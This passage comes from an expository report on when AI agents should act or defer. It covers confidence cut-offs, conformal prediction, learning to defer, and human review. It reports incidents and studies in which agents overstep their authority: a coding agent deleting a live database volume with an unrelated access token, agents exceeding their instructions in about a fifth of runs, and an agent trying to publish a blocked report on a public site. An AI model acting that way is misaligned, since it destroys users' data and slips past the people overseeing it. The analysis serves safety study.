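A table of past cases doesn't guarantee anything about future ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a cut-off that comes with a guarantee. The user sets a target error rate r\* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm sorts a graded sample by confidence and searches for a suitable cut-off, halving the range each time. At each cut-off it uses the number of mistakes to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, and it looks for the highest coverage that keeps this limit below the target. If R is the true error rate above the chosen cut-off, then

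P(R > r\*) < δ.

The method was tested on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and got 6.5% of them wrong. With a target error rate of 1% and δ of 0.001, the network answered 79% of new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%.

The guarantee assumes that the graded cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same source. It doesn't depend on the quality of the confidence figures, although poor ones may leave the error rate far from the target. It also needs many graded cases. The algorithm used about 5,000 photographs to choose its cut-off and could not have guaranteed an error rate below about one in 500, even if the network had classified them all correctly. The storage company's $1 million case requires an error rate of one in 12,000.

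Conformal prediction offers a similar guarantee for sets of answers. Suppose the storage agent scores three options for each database, which are to delete it, archive it or leave it alone. The company uses graded past cases to find the score that the right option reached 95% of the time. For a new database, it lists every option that reaches this score. With a small correction for sample size, the list will include the right option at least 95% of the time. The agent can act if the list has exactly one option and ask a person otherwise. Researchers have tried this approach with robots. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReDAct* that scoring every possible action can take too much computation when there are many.

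This guarantee assumes that the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails if the company starts using the agent on a new kind of database.

The 95% guarantee applies to all cases together, including those in which the agent asks. Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 cases the list has several options and always includes the right one. The guarantee allows 50 errors in total, and all 50 could fall in the other 500 cases, where the agent acts alone, making 10% of its unreviewed actions wrong. The errors could also all involve customer records. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee the same rate for every individual case, so a 95% guarantee doesn't mean that this database has a 95% chance of being unused.

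### Learning when to hand over

Unlike a confidence cut-off, learning to defer takes account of who will decide if the agent doesn't. Engineers train a rule on past cases that record both the system's answer and an expert's, so the rule can learn where each tends to be right. If the agent is right about customer records 90% of the time and the engineer on duty is right 85% of the time, a cut-off of 95% would still pass those cases to the engineer, which would add mistakes.

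Later versions of the method choose among several experts. The rule might send decisions about customer records to a database specialist who is right 99% of the time and leave decisions about test databases to the agent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns its language model's accuracy during deployment from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases.

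If the agent never asks about deletions it is sure of, nobody finds out whether a check would have changed any of them. The algorithm in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requests help in a small random share of the cases it would otherwise leave to the agent. It limits how often the agent goes without help that would have improved its output. Like the other guarantees, this one holds over a long run of decisions, not for any single decision.

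### Announcing the penalty for a mistake

Software outside the model can apply a cut-off, but developers can also try to teach the model itself to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests reward guessing, which teaches models not to abstain. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

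They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. This is the rule for acting or refraining again, with the penalty as the ratio of the loss to the gain. For the storage company's 98.3% threshold the penalty would be 59. For its 99.992% threshold it would be about 12,000, so a single mistake would wipe out the points from 12,000 right answers.

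Some tests, including some national exams, have penalised wrong answers before, but Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence target. When the target is hidden, the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. Stating it lets one model do best under every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers, which they call behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for this by changing the target and checking whether the model's errors and abstentions change as they should, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

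A model trained with a single fixed penalty for mistakes should learn only one confidence threshold for answering. If each mistake loses λ points, that threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 teaches a 50% threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt, mostly on questions with checkable answers.

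### Whether models act on their doubts

These methods work only if a model's confidence influences what it does. There is good evidence that it does when models answer questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded their confidence, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the other factors the researchers tested, such as how easily the relevant facts could be looked up.

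To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, the study compared the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, on questions where it was more and less confident. Adding the difference to the model's activity made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. The models also responded to instructions to abstain below a stated confidence threshold. The analysis excluded a fifth model because it abstained only 4% of the time.

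Agents have more trouble, partly because the reason to stop may appear only halfway through a job. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask. For example, one task is to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document, but in the altered task the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

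The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Some agents recognised the problem only after they had acted. When told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first and found no suitable seat. They then declined the task in their final messages, saying they could not rebook, which left the traveller without a flight.

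A model may also have a fair idea of its accuracy and still set the wrong threshold for deferring. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated thresholds that differed widely, even between models from the same developer. GPT-5-mini would hand over half its decisions at 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano would do so at 91%. In those tests, each model had a hint about its accuracy, such as that 91% of similar loan applications were approved.

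DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed cases over. This assumes that a model uses the same threshold for handing over with and without a hint. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on some online comments.

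The more overconfident models weren't consistently more willing to act. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy the most but still handed over most decisions, while GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy on most types of case and acted readily. A company therefore can't infer from an agent's calibration how cautious it will be.

The training that taught Qwen3.5-9B to weigh penalties almost perfectly also depended on the accuracy hints, which an agent deciding whether to delete a database usually wouldn't have. Without them, the model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It chose correctly about 84% of the time overall, because the exact figure hardly matters at extreme penalty ratios. When the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for handing over the decision, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

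### Passing decisions to a larger model

Developers can also base the decision to defer on token probabilities instead of the model's stated judgement. In ReDAct, a small, cheap model chooses each step of a task. If the token probabilities of its chosen action show too much uncertainty, a larger model chooses the step instead. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this on simulated household chores and a grid-world puzzle.

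On the chores, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone. The best version that could defer to GPT-5.2 succeeded 80.8% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.2 alone (78.3%), with the larger model choosing only about 15% of the steps. Deferring at random moments raised success to 77.0%, so most of the gain came from having the larger model choose some steps, and a smaller part came from deferring at the right ones. This fits the uncertainty measures' modest AUROC of about 0.7.

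*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested ReDAct's rule on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The rule changed success rates by about one percentage point or less, partly because deferring at an uncertain step doesn't always improve the outcome.

ReDAct's threshold is also based on cost rather than harm. Piatrashyn and colleagues set it so that the small model would defer about five times per task, which limits spending on the larger model. If a task had six irreversible steps, this rule would give no reason to check the sixth.

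*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) added a statistical guarantee. Its system runs a 7-billion-parameter model on a local device and defers to a larger one in the cloud. It also stops the small model's reasoning once the model has settled on an action, because Farzaneh and Simeone found that further reasoning could make it overconfident in a poor choice and so prevent deferral. They tried each combination of a stopping threshold and a deferral threshold on sample tasks and kept only those that passed a statistical test. With at least 90% probability, the chosen pair keeps average success above a set minimum and the share of deferred steps below a set limit.

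In the tests, the system met its floors and limits on average and used 43% to 65% less reasoning than versions that only deferred. But the floors were low, at 69% success on short programming problems, 52% on household tasks and 22% on questions that required several searches. The guarantee again depends on future tasks resembling the sample, and it does not identify which tasks will fail.

If no combination passes the test, the small model works alone and never defers. That makes sense when the main concern is the cost of using the cloud. But irreversible actions should all go to a reviewer by default until some threshold passes the test.

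### Impressive data and unknowable questions

An agent's surroundings can also change its willingness to act while barely changing its confidence. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 models to advise a client on whether a stock would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss over so short a period. The models could give a probability, search the web for information up to that day, or decline because nobody could know. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment and tested 40 cases with different amounts of data.

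| What the model saw | Share of decisions that were commitments |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different company | 3.5% |

The probabilities' average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel. The models' forecasts from the full panel were slightly worse than saying 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250.

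Aggarwal replaced the data to test whether the models were responding to information or only to its appearance. In a separate test on 24 cases, models committed 24.5% of the time with a panel of a few figures and 37.6% with a full panel of real ones. The rate was 38.3% when six indicators came from the wrong date and 36.8% when every figure was false. Averaged over the 12 models, false data raised the commitment rate about as much as real data did.

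The models could read the panels. In related tests on cryptocurrency prices, sports and weather, they made almost no errors on questions that the panel settled, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. They could also recognise an unknowable question when asked to. When told to judge first whether anyone could know the answer, they said no 90% of the time and then committed in only 0.4% of those cases. With the full panel, this instruction reduced commitments from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a similarly long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced them only to 47.6%.

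The models varied widely around these averages. In the test with invented data, the two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma committed at least 88% of the time whichever panel they saw. Four models never committed, though one of them mostly gave answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Almost all the effect came from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the full one and 70.8% with the partly invented one. The results also depended on the subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of the real full panels in this test but never in the related tests on cryptocurrency, sports and weather.

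Training removed the problem in a small model. Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, some of which included impressive but useless data. The trained model committed to an answer on none of the 40 stock cases, however much data they included, and it still answered questions that the data settled. With only 40 cases, its true rate of committing could be as high as about 9%. When shown two prices, it usually asked for a web search instead of declining, though a search couldn't reveal a future price.

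The training still worked when the prompt let the model reason, but not reliably when the prompt allowed only a decision and a probability. Under that format, most versions replaced some refusals with pointless searches, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, committed to an answer on all 48 unknowable cryptocurrency and weather questions and gave a probability each time. Many companies require short, fixed formats like this so that other software can read an agent's output.

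This is a preprint by a single author, with 24 to 40 cases in most comparisons, and the training fix was tried on only one small model. It also concerns forecasts rather than destructive acts. Telling a client that a stock has a 53% chance of rising does little harm and is arguably a fair answer, yet it counts as a commitment in the study. A model might or might not be more cautious about deleting a database. The study still gives the storage company a reason to test whether a polished usage dashboard makes its agent more likely to delete, even when the dashboard's figures are irrelevant.

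The company could also apply the cut-off in its own software instead of letting the model decide when to act. If commitments had counted only when the stated probability was at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full panel would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%. Such a cut-off stops an agent that acts despite its doubts, but not one that is confidently wrong. In *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a language model played a game with hidden information and stated its beliefs separately from its moves. When it captured a piece with high confidence, its belief was right in only 1 of 62 cases.

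## When the diagnosis was right and the action was disastrous

An agent can be right about a problem and still do great damage trying to fix it. The storage agent's 97% confidence applied only to its diagnosis. Several real accidents began with a diagnosis that was correct, or correct in the part that mattered most, but the people and agents involved then acted on another belief that nobody had checked.

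### Six claims in one deletion

Deleting something to fix a problem depends on the answers to six questions. The table applies them to the storage company.

| Question | The storage agent's answer | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong? | An unused copy is taking up space | Search the company's code for programs that read it |
| Which remedy fits? | Delete it | Ask whether moving it to cheaper storage would do |
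| What is the target? | The database that the command names | List what the command would delete, and on which server |
| What else does it touch? | Nothing | List everything that shares the same disk or folders |
| Can anyone recover it? | No, because there is no backup | Look for a backup and try restoring it |
| Is it authorised? | Yes | Ask whoever is responsible for the database |

If each answer has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.99^6, or about 94%. If the errors aren't independent, the chance is between 94% and 99%, reaching 99% when the errors always occur together. With independent errors, making the agent certain of its diagnosis would raise the chance only from 94.1% to 95.1%, and the agent would need about 99.7% confidence in each answer to be 98.3% sure of all six.

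A mistake about recovery makes other mistakes more expensive, whereas the other kinds make the action itself wrong. Suppose the company did have a backup, and a wrong deletion would cost $5,000 if the backup worked and $200,000 if it failed. If the backup is certain to work, the agent needs 98.3% confidence to skip a $50 check that catches 60% of mistakes. If the backup has a 99% chance of working, the average loss from a wrong deletion rises to $6,950 and the threshold to 98.8%. If it has only an 80% chance, the threshold is 99.8%.

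### Correct diagnoses and failed repairs

Some benchmarks score diagnosis and repair separately, and an agent's results on the two can differ. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 simulated failures in running cloud systems, with causes ranging from wrong settings to faulty disks. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist. It then tries to repair the system, and ordinary software checks whether the service has recovered.

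Across the combinations of agent and model, the rate of correct diagnosis ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and the rate of successful repair from 40.4% to 78.5%. The best repair rate was higher than the best diagnosis rate, so at least one agent must have repaired faults it had not correctly diagnosed. When several faults occurred at once, agents tended to reach only partial conclusions and missed chances to fix them all.

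In security work, an agent can be much better at finding a problem than at fixing it. *SecRespond* (2026) tests agents on computer systems that an intruder has already broken into. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on finding traces of the attack and 36% on planning the response. Most of this difference came from incomplete fixes. Agents often started with a correct command, such as stopping a malicious program, but did not finish the repair.

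These failures are much milder than the accidents below, because a failed repair usually leaves the service as broken as it was, while deleting the wrong thing destroys something that was working.

### GitLab and the wrong server

The clearest example involves no AI. In January 2017, GitLab.com, a website where programmers store and discuss code, ran on a primary database and a secondary one that could take over if the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how heavy load made the secondary fall so far behind that it could no longer catch up. The engineers correctly concluded that they had to empty the secondary and copy the primary onto it again.

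An engineer emptied the secondary and started the copying program, which hung without explanation. The team changed several settings and tried again, but it hung again. One engineer then guessed that the earlier attempts had left stray files on the secondary that were blocking the copy. This narrower guess was wrong, because the program normally prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data. The engineer went to empty the secondary's data directory again but ran the command on the primary, deleting about 300 GB of data before noticing and stopping it.

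The wrong guess would have done little harm on the secondary, the intended server, because the team had already emptied it once. The disaster came from acting on the wrong server, much as in wrong-site surgery, where a surgeon performs the right operation on the wrong part of the body.

The team was also wrong about recovery. There were no nightly backups, because the backup program was too old a version for the database and stopped with an error each time. It sent warnings by email, but the mail system rejected them. GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed that the other backups were enough. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without that copy, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. It still lost about six hours' worth, affecting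 roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

According to the postmortem, the engineer "wasn't too sure what was going on" before the deletion. This doubt, the closest thing to a confidence report in any of the four cases, was about why the copy had stalled. A rule requiring a second opinion whenever someone was unsure of the diagnosis might have stopped the deletion, but only by luck, since the engineer apparently had no doubt about which server the command would run on.

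GitLab afterwards planned to make its engineers' terminal prompts show more clearly which server they were using. It chose not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that a tested way of restoring data would help after both mistaken deletions and disk failures, while a safer delete command would not help with disk failures.

### DataTalks.Club and the old record

At DataTalks.Club, the agent reasoned soundly from facts that were no longer true because a file had changed. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written by the course platform's owner under the name alexeyondata, describes using Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2026 to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". Claude advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but the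 owner combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The state file was still on the owner's old computer. With no record of the existing resources, Terraform began creating everything again. The owner noticed a long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent identified them and began removing them through Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, the owner copied the old state file to the new computer and told the agent where it was, so the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

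The agent then said that because Terraform had created the duplicates, removing them with Terraform instead "would be cleaner and simpler". It was right about where the duplicates came from, and the owner found the step logical and let it go ahead. But the agent had already replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the live course platform. The command to destroy everything listed in that file therefore removed the platform's database, network and servers.

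In terms of the six questions, the agent's diagnosis was correct and its remedy was reasonable, but it had the wrong target. The command contained no server or database name that could have looked suspicious, because the list of things to destroy was in the state file. An agent that was 99% sure of its plan before the file changed would have had to reread the file to learn that its confidence was no longer justified.

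The owner was watching and could have stopped the agent, so inattention alone doesn't explain the approval. An hour earlier, the owner had caught a mistake from a list of resources. This time, the owner judged an explanation, which was good. A list of what the command was about to destroy would have included the course platform. According to the owner, the command ran with Terraform's automatic approval, which skips the usual request for confirmation.

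The automatic backups disappeared along with the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a copy that customers could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. The owner, alexeyondata, took the blame and now reads each Terraform plan and runs the commands by hand. Rather than assuming that recovery will work, alexeyondata also set up a nightly test that restores a backup and checks that the database works.

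### PocketOS and the shared volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on April 24, 2026, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software, and correctly found that some login credentials did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at the hosting company Railway.

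After the diagnosis, the agent got almost every question wrong. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that deleting a volume would have repaired the credentials. The volume was not limited to the test version, and deleting it also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It sent the command using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token for managing web addresses.

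The token worked because it gave access to the whole account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. Either way, Railway's software could check only whether the token was valid, not whether PocketOS wanted the volume deleted.

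PocketOS eventually got its data back. Crane's post, written before Railway had finished looking, says that the newest usable backup was three months old. Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, and on April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data again. The recovery came too late for the Saturday after the deletion, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

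Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route, which would have made this deletion easy to undo.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's reply when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, had not checked, and had broken the rules in its instructions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training and from the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. By then, the conversation showed that the database had been destroyed and the founder was angry. The agent was likely to apologize for guessing whether it had earlier been 50% sure, had been 99% sure, or had never considered the question.

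The explanation may still be correct about what the agent did. A log of its commands would show whether the agent checked which systems used the volume before deleting it. The explanation can't replace that log, and neither would show how confident the agent would have said it was if asked beforehand.

### Kiro and two accounts of an outage

The facts are disputed in the case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that AWS engineers let Kiro make changes in December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was then interrupted for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, who did not need the second person's approval that was normally required. Employees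 also described another outage, involving a different Amazon coding tool. One employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects this account. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

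The two accounts disagree mainly about who or what to blame. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. An agent could have made a poor choice that the wrong permissions allowed it to carry out. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a sensible precaution under either explanation.

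Neither side has said what fault Kiro was trying to fix or whether it diagnosed it correctly. Deleting and rebuilding a broken environment is often a reasonable repair in cloud computing, because engineers keep instructions for rebuilding it. If the Financial Times is right, the problem may have been that Kiro did this to a system in use. No one has reported any permanent loss of data, so this case is weaker evidence about irreversible actions than the others.

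### Nobody recorded a confidence figure

None of the published accounts gives a confidence figure from before the action. The agent at DataTalks.Club stated a reason but no probability. For PocketOS, the only explanation available came after the action, and nothing comparable is public about Kiro. The cases therefore can't show that a confidence threshold would have allowed these actions.

A supporter of thresholds could argue that asking the right question would have prevented some of these actions. If PocketOS had required its agent to estimate the chance that only the test version used the volume, the agent might have answered 60% and had to ask for approval. That possibility is a good reason to request an estimate for each of the six claims instead of one for the whole plan.

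The argument is less convincing for the other two deletions. GitLab's engineer thought the command was running on the secondary, and the agent at DataTalks.Club gave no sign of doubting what the state file contained. Either might well have given a high percentage if asked how confident they were. Checking the server's name or reading the list of resources would have helped more than another estimate, because it would have supplied a fact that the engineer or agent lacked. A company can also have ordinary software make such checks before every deletion, however confident the agent is.

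The accidents also don't show how often agents make such mistakes, because people write long accounts of deleted databases and rarely write about deletions that went well. Four accidents in a thousand deletions would lead to the same articles as four in a hundred million.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Researchers have run large controlled experiments on only one of the six claims, authorisation. Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, found that agents overstepped their instructions in 19.2% of runs. As at PocketOS, nothing technical stopped the agents.

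An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still exceed its permission. In one test task, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and allows it to consult an online forum. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply there that included sensitive code. It then reported the correct fix, so a grader who looked only at the answer would have given it full marks.

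Finishing a task was a poor predictor of staying within instructions. Agents finished 6,327 of the 6,864 runs and overstepped in 19.1% of the finished ones, almost exactly the overall rate. Among the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software, those that finished more tasks were no more or less likely to overstep. The highest rate of overstepping in any combination was 26.6%, with GLM 5.3, and the lowest was 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, though both finished about 95% of their tasks. Even an agent's perfectly calibrated estimate of whether it will complete a task is therefore of little use in predicting whether it will stay within its authority.

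The surrounding software mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's software for building agents and in 18.9% with Anthropic's.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs when the pressure was innocent, such as something in the files or in an earlier message, and in 17.6% when it came from a planted malicious instruction. The credential mismatch at PocketOS was an innocent pressure, an obstacle to a routine job.

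*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) also studies agents that exceed their authority without an attacker. It distinguishes between using data they were not given, using tools they were not allowed to use, doing more than the user asked, and continuing after they should have stopped. Collecting too much data was the most common problem and tended to happen early in a task, while doing more than the user asked and continuing too long came later. A company that reviewed only an agent's opening plan would tend to miss these later problems.

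Zhang and colleagues found that agents did something the user had not authorised in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of work. It may not all be due to asking, since an agent that is careful enough to ask may also be more careful in other ways. The simulated user always refused an unauthorised action if the agent proposed it, whereas a real user might be busy or might say yes without thinking. Even with this ideal user available, agents asked before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

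## What a review adds

An agent's confidence indicates what will probably happen if it goes ahead. Whether to review the action also depends on the intervention value, which is how much better the expected outcome is if someone steps in than if the agent continues. Two actions with the same chance of failure can have very different intervention values.

Suppose the storage agent is 97% confident in each of two database deletions, and that confidence is accurate. Each deletion would gain the company $500 if right and cost it $50,000 if wrong, and a review costs $50. The engineer on duty built the first database and would catch 90% of mistakes about it. Nobody still at the company knows what the second database is for, so the engineer could only reread the agent's evidence and would catch no mistakes.

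| Choice | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without review | −$1,015 | −$1,015 |
| Review, then delete if approved | $285 | −$1,065 |
| Leave it alone | $0 | $0 |

The company should review the first deletion and give up the second. The intervention value is $1,300 for the first and −$50 for the second, but the agent's confidence is the same for both, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

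### Trying every option from the same point

A company can rarely measure intervention value from its logs, because they record only what followed the choice somebody made. To get around this, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, recorded small agents doing household chores in the ALFWorld simulator, then replayed each run up to a chosen step and checked that it matched the original. From that step, they separately tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to the simulator's built-in expert planner, and quitting. Success earned one point, failure lost one and quitting earned nothing, with small deductions for each step and handoff.

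Controllers are small programs trained on the results to choose one of the three options from what is visible at that step. A controller's regret is the average number of points by which its choice falls short of the best option.

The main experiment compared controllers that had the same 26 inputs, learning method and procedure for setting cut-offs. The controller that learned to predict whether the agent would fail if it continued had a regret of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for one that learned to predict how many points a handoff would earn. The failure predictor did badly because a high risk of failure can call for either handing over or quitting. When the predicted risk was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%.

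Recalibrating the agents' stated confidence with Platt scaling cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after the researchers chose new cut-offs. Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a cut-off separate them. Calibration still matters when a cut-off is calculated from costs.

Zhang and colleagues then ran controllers live on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after each handoff.

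| How the controller decided | Handed off | Succeeded | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always let the agent continue | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Predicted risk of failure | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Predicted results of the options | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |

The last controller succeeded more often with fewer handoffs, but under this scoring it did barely better than quitting at the first step, which would have scored −0.01.

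The agents were 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, and the tasks were simulated. The gains were also much smaller where the intervention was less effective. On mathematics problems and questions that require several documents, the same model checked its own answer, and regret fell by only 0.03 and 0.02 respectively. A handoff also differs from a review, since the stronger model finishes the whole job and a reviewer may only stop one action. The storage company could use this method on simulated databases, but it can't delete a live one and then return to the same situation to see what an engineer would have said.

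### When stepping in does harm

An intervention can also spoil work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch agents and predict failure, which it did well (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last step and had the agent try again. On questions that require several documents, this cut the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, but left GLM-4.7's at 70%.

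Let q be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and b the share of otherwise successful tasks that it breaks. The success rate changes by

qr − (1 − q)b,

which is above zero only when q > b/(r + b). In a trial on ALFWorld, the intervention rescued about 12% of failing tasks and broke about 56% of successful ones, so it could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best version of the intervention raised success by 2.8 percentage points.

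On the document questions, all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent had the right answer and then abandoned it. Even with a perfect predictor, intervening only on failing tasks would have raised success by just 4 to 8 points.

Even when a reviewer only approves or refuses a deletion, a refusal affects what the agent does next, because agents look for ways around obstacles. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

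### How people review in practice

People approve almost everything agents ask to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Planting a bad request is a better test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a separate model that can block an agent's actions, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the storage company's engineer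 would, and Anthropic was arguing that its classifier should replace permission requests. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 60% catch rate assumed for the engineer's $50 check.

When a mistake costs $5,000, putting 13.6% into the formula lowers the confidence needed to skip that check from 98.3% to 92.6%. The storage agent's 97% confidence would then be enough, although the agent would be no safer than before.

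Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. Monitoring works well for a coding mistake that someone can correct, but a deletion may be over before anyone interrupts it.

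Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. People reviewing an agent's work may likewise approve a deletion they should have rejected, because approving it takes one click and showing that it is wrong may take an hour.

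Many laws that require human oversight have the same weakness. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto junior staff. Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone, but proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm.

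### Checks that fail together

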